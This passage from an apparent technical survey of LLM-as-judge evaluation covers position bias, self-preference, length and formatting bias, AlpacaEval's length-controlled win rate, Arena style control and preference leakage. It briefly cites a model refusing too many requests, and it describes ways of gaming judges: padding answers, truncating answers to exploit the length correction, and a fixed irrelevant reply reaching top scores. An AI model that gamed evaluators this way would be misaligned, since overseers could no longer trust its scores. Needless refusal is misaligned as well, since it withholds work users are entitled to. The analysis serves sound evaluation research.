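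Soumik's results on 400 real comparisons from MT-Bench are more informative. The table shows how often each judge declared a tie when it saw one order, and how often the result was a tie when it saw both orders and conflicts counted as ties. The last two columns show how many verdicts for each answer were lost by using both orders instead of one.

| Judge | Ties with one order | Ties with both orders | Verdicts lost by the first answer | Verdicts lost by the second answer |
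|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% | 28 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% | 48 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 17% | 30 | 23 |

The extra ties come from comparisons on which the order changed the verdict. Depending on the judge, this happened on at least 8% to 18% of comparisons. All five judges lost more verdicts for the first answer than for the second, so they still leaned toward the answer that they read first. (GPT-4o's losses are slightly too high because nine of its comparisons are missing from the test with both orders.)

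These judges are probably more consistent than GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 were. Whether they are more consistent than the GPT-4 of 2023 is less certain, because GPT-4 also rarely changed its verdict on the many unequal pairs in MT-Bench. Position bias is still large enough that evaluators should balance the order of the answers.

### Why self-preference is hard to measure

Position bias can be tested by swapping the order of two answers, but self-preference is harder to test because there is no equally simple way to change who wrote an answer while keeping the answer the same. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that six models received from each automatic judge with those they received from people. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other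 than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that self-preference exists.

Errors in human votes could produce some of the gap without any favouritism. Zheng and colleagues' agreement figures imply that an expert disagrees with the majority about 11% of the time. If GPT-4's answer were really better in 90% of comparisons, experts with that error rate would give it a win rate of $0.9 \times 0.89 + 0.1 \times 0.11$, or 81%. A perfect judge would report 90% and so appear to favour GPT-4 by nine points. The same effect occurs for any model that is much better than its opponents, and GPT-4 was the strongest of the six.

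An error rate of 11% cannot create a gap of more than 11 points, so random errors probably don't explain all of Claude v1's advantage. Voters may also make the same mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors, which can make the gap larger. Or the judge may favour the same qualities in an answer when judging as when writing, and so prefer its own answers for their content without recognising them as its own.

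A controlled test of self-preference would need the same answer written in the styles of different models. But Zheng and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer in another model's style can easily change its quality.

### Hidden authors and false labels

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference to self-recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). As Chae, Kim and colleagues summarise the finding in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the better a model could recognise its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, since a stronger model may be better at recognising its own answers and also write better ones. Familiarity could also explain the preference, because a judge may favour text with low perplexity, meaning text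 it would have been likely to produce itself, whoever wrote it.

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test by having ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same ten models then graded all 300 selections on four seven-point scales without being told which model had made each one.

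Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average grades than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. To separate quality from favouritism, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\,\text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}}$$

Here "self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The three $u$ terms account for strict and lenient judges, for models that make better selections in general, and for the quality of each particular selection. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is the advantage that a judge gives its own selections after these adjustments. It was 0.18 points across all ten judges and 0.003 after removing two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores.

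Although the average is near zero, some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down. When Chae and colleagues allowed $\beta_S$ to differ between judges, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the scale. The design also removes the phrasing by which a judge might recognise its own essay, so it can't rule out self-preference in ordinary comparisons.

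The second experiment tested whether a claim about authorship alone can change a grade. For each judge, the team matched 40 of the judge's own selections with 40 by other models that the judge had graded almost equally. The judge then graded each selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with a label attributing it to another language model. Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average grade by 0.43 points, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02 points.

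All ten judges gave higher grades to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as someone else's, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with its grades for unlabelled work, Claude Opus 4.7 graded work labelled as its own 0.28 points higher and barely changed its grades for work labelled as someone else's. GPT-5.5 graded work labelled as someone else's 0.34 points lower and barely changed its grades for work labelled as its own. In a follow-up test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility grade by 0.12.

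Evaluators can avoid the label effect by hiding which model wrote each answer, as win-rate tests usually do. The effect matters more when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the prompt may say who wrote it. The evidence for blind self-preference is weaker now than in 2023, mainly because researchers have better ways to control for quality, so it doesn't establish that judges have become more impartial. Chae and colleagues cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers to hard questions.

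### Wrong answers that mislead the judge

A judge can misgrade answers to maths problems that it can solve itself. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 correctly calculates the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but adds them up to $295 and declares the second assistant right. When GPT-4 solves the same problem without seeing these answers, it gets the correct total of $280.

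On the team's ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. This fell to 6 when the judging prompt asked GPT-4 to solve the problem before comparing the answers, and to 3 with reference-guided grading, in which the judging prompt included a solution GPT-4 had generated separately.

The separate prompt matters because GPT-4 can copy a mistake even when it has to reason step by step. One question asks how many integers satisfy $|x+5| < 10$. The answer is 19 (the integers from −14 to 4). One assistant gave this answer, while the other found the right range but counted 20. GPT-4's own solution followed the second assistant's almost word for word, including the miscount, and it marked the correct answer wrong. Without the assistants' answers in the prompt, GPT-4 counted 19.

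With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 is more convincing. The result also shows why consistent verdicts on maths questions are not necessarily correct, since a judge with no position bias can still copy the same mistake in both orders.

Judges have improved more on this kind of error than on any other. In Tan and colleagues' tests, reasoning models were much better than GPT-4o at picking correct answers, though still far from perfect on knowledge questions. Evaluators don't benefit from this progress if they stay with an old judge, such as AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo, to keep scores comparable.

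A reference solution helps only if the judge uses it. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, had judges check whether answers to factual questions matched a given reference. They compared the verdicts with people's using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and people agree, and $c$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. With 85% agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.70. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 reached 0.627, a program that only searches for the reference text within the answer reached 0.651, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.726.

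Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 relied too much on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to "overthink" and to ignore whether the answer was true, its kappa rose to 0.725. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge.

### Judging in other languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages. It turned each multiple-choice question into a comparison between the correct option and a wrong one. After filtering, 11,478 questions remained per language. The judges were GPT-5.1, four general open models and two models trained to judge.

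When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. In those last two, Llama 3.3 70B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did little better than guessing. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the pattern, since judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more text online. The gaps between languages were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in maths and engineering, where more of the content is the same in every language.

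Zhou and colleagues measured judges' preference for English by pairing an English option with one in another language. If a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct option is in English and 60% of the time when it is in Swahili, its overall accuracy is 70%, but it favours English by 20 points. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English option, although the prompt told them to ignore the language. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, usually favoured the other language.

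This is partly the familiarity effect, since text in Yoruba has a higher perplexity for most models than the same text in English. But perplexity correlated with preference at only around −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. For M-Prometheus-14B, using language alongside perplexity to predict preference improved the prediction most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

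Swapping the order does not remove this bias, because the judge prefers the English answer in either position. Evaluators can avoid it by requiring both models to answer in the same language, but the judge will still be less accurate in that language. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are mainly or entirely in English, so the problem hardly affects their published scores, but it does affect a developer who uses the same judges to compare models in Swahili. If the judge is close to guessing, the win rate will be close to 50% whichever model is better.

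### Panels of judges

If different judges favour different models, averaging their verdicts should cancel some of the bias. Verga and colleagues at Cohere combined three small judges from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had this panel and GPT-4 each rank models on Arena-Hard's prompts, then measured how well each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's.

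| Judge | Kendall's correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.778 |

The panel did better than any single judge, though by a small absolute margin, and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The paper describes nine models. In a ranking of nine, the panel would put 32 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the Arena, compared with 30 for GPT-4.

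As a judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena voters ranked it fourth. On a set of factual questions that require several searches, a model's score exceeded the human graders' score by the most when the model judged its own answers. On a similar set, the errors of a panel of judges had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the evaluated models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Averaging the judges' scores therefore helped, even though the panel included GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge.

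A panel dilutes self-preference but does not remove it. If a judge adds nine points to the win rate of its own developer's models, it still adds three as one of three panel members. Models from all three developers may receive this bonus, but a fourth developer's models would not. Averaging also does not reduce biases that all members share, such as a preference for English or for the first answer. Soumik cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that judging with several models amplified some biases.

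Cohere had an interest in the result, since its model was both on the panel and among those evaluated. Its annotators also supplied the human grades for the factual questions. Verga and colleagues did not test the panel on maths or reasoning, where three judges that cannot solve a problem may well outvote one that can.

### Comparing the remedies

Soumik tested several remedies on the same judges and comparisons. The combined method judges each pair in both orders, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. For MT-Bench, the table shows agreement with human labels, including ties. For LLMBar, it shows accuracy, because each pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially attractive.

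| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, step-by-step | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
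| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

No remedy worked equally well for all judges. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, both clearly more than chance would explain, but it barely changed agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning never lowered a judge's result on either test and takes only one call per comparison, so it is a sensible default for an untested judge.

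Judging each pair in both orders seems to help on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, but much of this difference comes from how agreement is scored. Human raters called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties. A judge that almost never declares a tie misses nearly all of these, so it gains some agreement when conflicting verdicts are counted as ties. Claude Sonnet 4's gain comes from something else, because it declared fewer ties with the combined method than with the plain prompt.

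On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. Soumik recommends against swapping on such tests because it discards correct verdicts. This matters much less for a win rate, where a conflict between the two orders counts as half a win. If the judge picks the right answer in only one of the two orders, a single random order also gives half a win on average. Soumik's result is a reason not to use swapping when each comparison needs a definite verdict, for example when selecting training data.

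Developers can also train a judge to resist these biases. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three stages. It learned first to judge by explicit criteria, then to prefer sound verdicts when the answers' order, length or format changed, and finally to reach the same conclusion whether it graded answers separately or compared them. Its agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Most of that gain came from the rest of the training rather than the middle stage, which targets bias directly, because agreement still reached 75.7% without that stage.

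## Length bias and the length-controlled win rate

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour the longer of two answers more than its content justifies. An evaluator can balance the order of the answers and hide who wrote them, but cannot hide which is longer. The bias is hard to measure because longer answers often do contain more of what the user wanted.

### A taste that people share

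In AlpacaFarm's comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64% of the time. Crowdworkers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, and simulated annotators 63%. Because people and models had similar preferences, Dubois and colleagues did not correct the first version of AlpacaEval for length.

These percentages don't prove a bias. Answers from SFT 10k, AlpacaFarm's starting model, averaged 278 characters, or two or three sentences. At that length, the longer of two answers may be more useful. The figures for lists probably reflect length too, since answers with lists tend to be longer.

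Training on such preferences produces longer answers. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, the average length rose from 278 characters for SFT 10k to 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. (The paper's main text gives the PPO figure in tokens, apparently by mistake, since its appendix lists 637.7 characters and the team capped answers at 300 tokens.) Further optimisation lengthened answers to 705 characters for best-of-128 and 863 for PPO after 80 steps instead of 20.

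Best-of-$n$ gives the clearest evidence of why answers get longer. It only picks among SFT 10k's answers, so most of the added length must come from the reward model scoring long answers higher.

The extra text was not always accurate. Asked who made Berlin, SFT 10k replied in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model trained in simulation wrote a long history in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later renamed the city "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether training on comparisons improved their models' knowledge or faithfulness to the facts.

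However, a long answer isn't always preferred. Untuned LLaMA-7B wrote the longest answers in the study, averaging 950 characters, but people preferred them to text-davinci-003's only 6.5% of the time.

### Padding and added detail

To separate length from content, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers with numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, doubling each list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed on 2 of the 23 (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each failed on 21 (91.3%). All three had declared ties when the two answers were identical, so the padding must have changed their verdicts.

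GPT-4 did well against repetition, which is fairly easy to spot, but not against subtler differences in length. For their paper on length control, Dubois and colleagues added a sentence to several models' prompts asking for either a concise answer or as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference in AlpacaEval 2.0. When it was also the model being tested, its concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons with its ordinary answers, and its detailed answers won 64.3%. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when it gave more detail, above the ordinary answers of Mixtral 8x7B (18.3%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%).

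These prompts, unlike the padded lists, change what an answer contains. A concise answer may leave out something useful, and *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites evidence that changes in style can affect how well a model performs. Some of the 41-point swing may therefore reflect real differences in quality. The swing is still a problem for a leaderboard meant to compare models, because a developer can move up by adding one sentence to the prompt.

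### The regression behind the correction

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, reference $b$ and instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

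$\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The model term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $\ell_m - \ell_b$ across instructions. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's preference between these two models depends on length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference model, and the $\psi$ values allow models to respond differently to that difficulty.

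The regression can separate length from general strength because the length difference varies from one instruction to the next. If the judge favours a model more often on the instructions where its answers are relatively long, $\phi_{m,b}$ is positive. If a model's answers are always longer by about the same amount, the two terms are hard to tell apart.

$\tanh$ limits the effect of length. It is 0 when the answers are equally long, 0.76 when the difference is one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and almost 1 at three. Without it, every extra paragraph would count as much in the regression as the one before, and a few very long answers could dominate the fit.

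Dubois and colleagues first estimate $\gamma_x$ from all models together, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change existing leaderboard scores. They also add a small penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, since developers could otherwise raise their corrected scores by cutting off weak answers.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining predictions over the $N$ instructions:

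$$W_{\text{LC}}(m,b) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, so the model is somewhat weaker than the reference, and the length coefficient is 0.8. On an instruction with $\gamma_x = 0$, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The length term is $0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.61$, and the total is 0.21. The predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.21)$, or 55%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the chance would rise only to 59%, and no further increase in length could raise it above 60%.

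The corrected score keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. When a model is compared with itself, the strengths and $\psi$ values cancel and the length difference is zero, so the score is $\sigma(0) = 50\%$. When the two models swap roles, every term changes sign, including the length term, because $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$. Since $\sigma(-u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$, the two win rates add up to 100%. In the example, the correction lowers the model's chance of winning from 55% to 40% and raises the reference's from 45% to 60%.

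### What changed on the leaderboard

The correction made the results much less sensitive to whether a model was asked to be brief or detailed. The table shows win rates in per cent against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
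| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The improvement was smaller for the other models. The June 2023 GPT-4 still gains 12 points between its concise and detailed answers, compared with 14 before. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly in points but shrank relative to the model's higher corrected score. On average, the standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% of the score to 10%. Even a perfect correction might not bring it to zero, because a concise answer can be worse for reasons other than its length.

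Length control raised many models' scores because the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes long answers, averaging 2,049 characters. Proprietary models, which often wrote much shorter answers, gained the most. Scores fell for several open models that wrote longer answers than the reference.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
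| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Snorkel Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual KTO Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

Before the length correction, the Snorkel model ranked second, behind GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues found the largest drops among open models trained on preferences, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

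The new ranking was also closer to the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98. By the formula for $\rho$, this means the typical difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement is likely but not certain, because a resampling test of whether chance could explain it gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

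Arena voters also like long answers, and in April 2024 the Arena's ratings did not adjust for length. If the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had valued length exactly as much as the voters did, removing the effect of length from the win rate should have made it match the Arena's ratings less closely. The match improved, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than the voters did.

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the result on instructions where the model's answer is longer with the result where it is shorter. Its correlation with the Arena was 0.95, but it can be unstable. If a model writes the longer answer on 780 of 805 instructions, the other 25 determine half its score. A length-normalised win rate divides the original score by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, but two opponents' scores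 generally no longer add up to 100%. With both methods, scores varied by 15% across the three prompts.

### When length is part of quality

The length-controlled win rate estimates how a model would do with answers of a different length, which nobody has seen. A model that normally writes 1,000 characters might write a better or worse answer if it had to write 2,000. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. Someone choosing a chatbot for its thorough explanations may not want that.

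The correction can also lower a model's win rate when the judge has no length bias. Suppose such a judge evaluates a model that knows a lot about half of the test topics. On those topics the model writes long, detailed answers and wins 70% of comparisons. On the others it writes as much as the reference and wins 40%. Its true win rate is 55%, but it wins more often when its answers are long, so the regression attributes the difference to length. If the instruction term and the small penalty don't account for the pattern, the corrected win rate is 40%, the same reduction as in the earlier example with a biased judge.

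The instruction term helps only if the topics are also unusually easy or hard for the reference model. The proof in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* implies that more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't solve the problem either. An evaluator would need outside evidence, such as human votes on answers edited to change their length but not their content.

Some evidence suggests that raters penalize short answers too heavily. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short. Some penalty is fair, since a short answer can fail to meet the request, but a reader who wants correct information should usually prefer a short true answer to a long false one. Correcting for length addresses only part of this problem, because it doesn't identify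 which answer is false.

### Style control in the Arena

In August 2024, the Arena team applied a similar correction to people's votes in *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), responding to users who wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already offered an explanation based on a reading of votes between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: GPT-4o mini used lists and line breaks in a distinctive way, and Claude tended to refuse too many requests.

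The team added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model. They were the length of an answer in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in its markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for formatting. With strengths $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, the chance that $A$ beats $B$ becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

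where $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in $A$'s answer and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together, and the ranking then uses only the strengths.

The Arena divides the difference in length by the combined length, which makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2% of their combined length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. For a given pair of models, AlpacaEval's formula treats both 20-token gaps alike. The Arena also estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each.

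| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of 1, as the term usually implies, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The same increase in lists would give 51%. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappeared when the regression included length. Length may also explain AlpacaFarm's 69% preference for lists, since that figure doesn't adjust for it.

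The correction changed the ranks of several models, some of which shared a place with others:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose much further with the markdown correction than with the length correction, although length has the larger coefficient. Claude 3 Opus presumably used little formatting, and a model's rating depends on how much its style differs from its opponents' as well as on voters' tastes. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

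LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and cannot rule out a link between length and quality. For example, working through a reasoning question step by step makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be correct, so style control would remove some of the credit the model deserves. The team planned to run randomised trials, which would address this problem more directly.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena's *sentiment control* page repeats the warning about observational data, since a positive tone may go with better answers.

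In 2026 the team used the same approach for two biases unrelated to style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of users' conversations with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models in March. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The team added a term for each bias to the regression in May, when these votes began to count toward the rankings.

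### Length and formatting in newer judges

Length bias now varies widely between judges. Soumik also tested his five judges on 50 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded to nearly three times their original length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a judge with no length bias scores 0. He scored formatting bias the same way, using pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose.

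| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models clearly preferred the padded answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned the other way, but it preferred the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the Gemini judges may also have favoured it because it resembled their own text.

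To check whether judges reward length when it is useful, Soumik took 25 thorough answers and cut each to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which had not favored padded answers, do reward useful length. The result is less informative about the other three, because a judge that favors long answers regardless of content would also pass.

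Four of the five judges preferred markdown more strongly than they preferred either longer or shorter answers. To check whether people found the formatted answers easier to read, Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other judges. Two annotators can't represent readers in general, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of his remedies reduced length bias in all the judges.

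Even with style effects removed, a judge's preferences might not track anything else that developers care about. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared automatic judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation between them.

AlpacaEval's length coefficients are fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, so anyone who switches judges has to refit the regression. The correction might be close to zero with a judge like GPT-4o and large with Llama 3.3. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include other features, such as the presence of lists, but their published correction covers only length. A model can therefore still gain on AlpacaEval from formatting that the judge favors.

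## What happens when models are trained toward the judge

Developers can raise a model's win rate by improving its answers or by adding features the judge favors regardless of quality. Training on comparisons can do both at once, because a label records which answer won but not why. A judge that ranks current models well may therefore rank later ones badly, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### When a clue becomes a target

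AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers tended to prefer the longer answer, so length was a modest predictor of what people wanted. Dubois and colleagues point out in their paper on length control that such a predictor can lose its value once developers optimise for the metric. Suppose two equally good models answer 100 questions, and people prefer the longer answer on 70 of them. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with people 70% of the time. One developer then trains their model to pad every answer until it is longer than the other model's. If people ignore the padding, they still prefer each model on 50 questions. But the judge now gives the padded model a 100% win rate, so the judge agrees with people only 50% of the time.

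If many teams try different training methods and publish the ones that raise the win rate, some of those methods will work by making answers longer, even if nobody intends it. This resembles the over-optimisation of a reward model in AlpacaFarm, but it happens across a whole field.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard fits this account, since the length correction hurt open models trained on preferences the most. Three models with "PairRM" in their names fell eight places each. PairRM is a ready-made reward model that developers use to build preference data, so all three may have learned to write long answers from it. Rank is a crude measure, though, because scores near the bottom of the leaderboard are close together. Guanaco-13B fell 12 places there after losing half a percentage point.

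A correction for length can be exploited too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only those that were much better than the reference model's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. They added a penalty to prevent this, but the corrected win rate was still 12.2%. In a more extreme case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, not the MT-Bench team) showed that a fixed reply unrelated to the question could get top scores.

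### One model family in three roles

A model can also learn a judge's preferences from its training data. A developer might use GPT-4 to write the demonstrations, label the preference data and then judge the finished model. The model learns GPT-4's style from the first two steps, and GPT-4 may favor that style when judging.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then tuned copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They chose base models because an instruction-tuned model might already have learned from another model's answers. Each teacher then judged comparisons between the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

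Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$ against the student of teacher $j$, and $W_{ii}$ the win rate that teacher $i$ gives to its own student in the same match. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \qquad A_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

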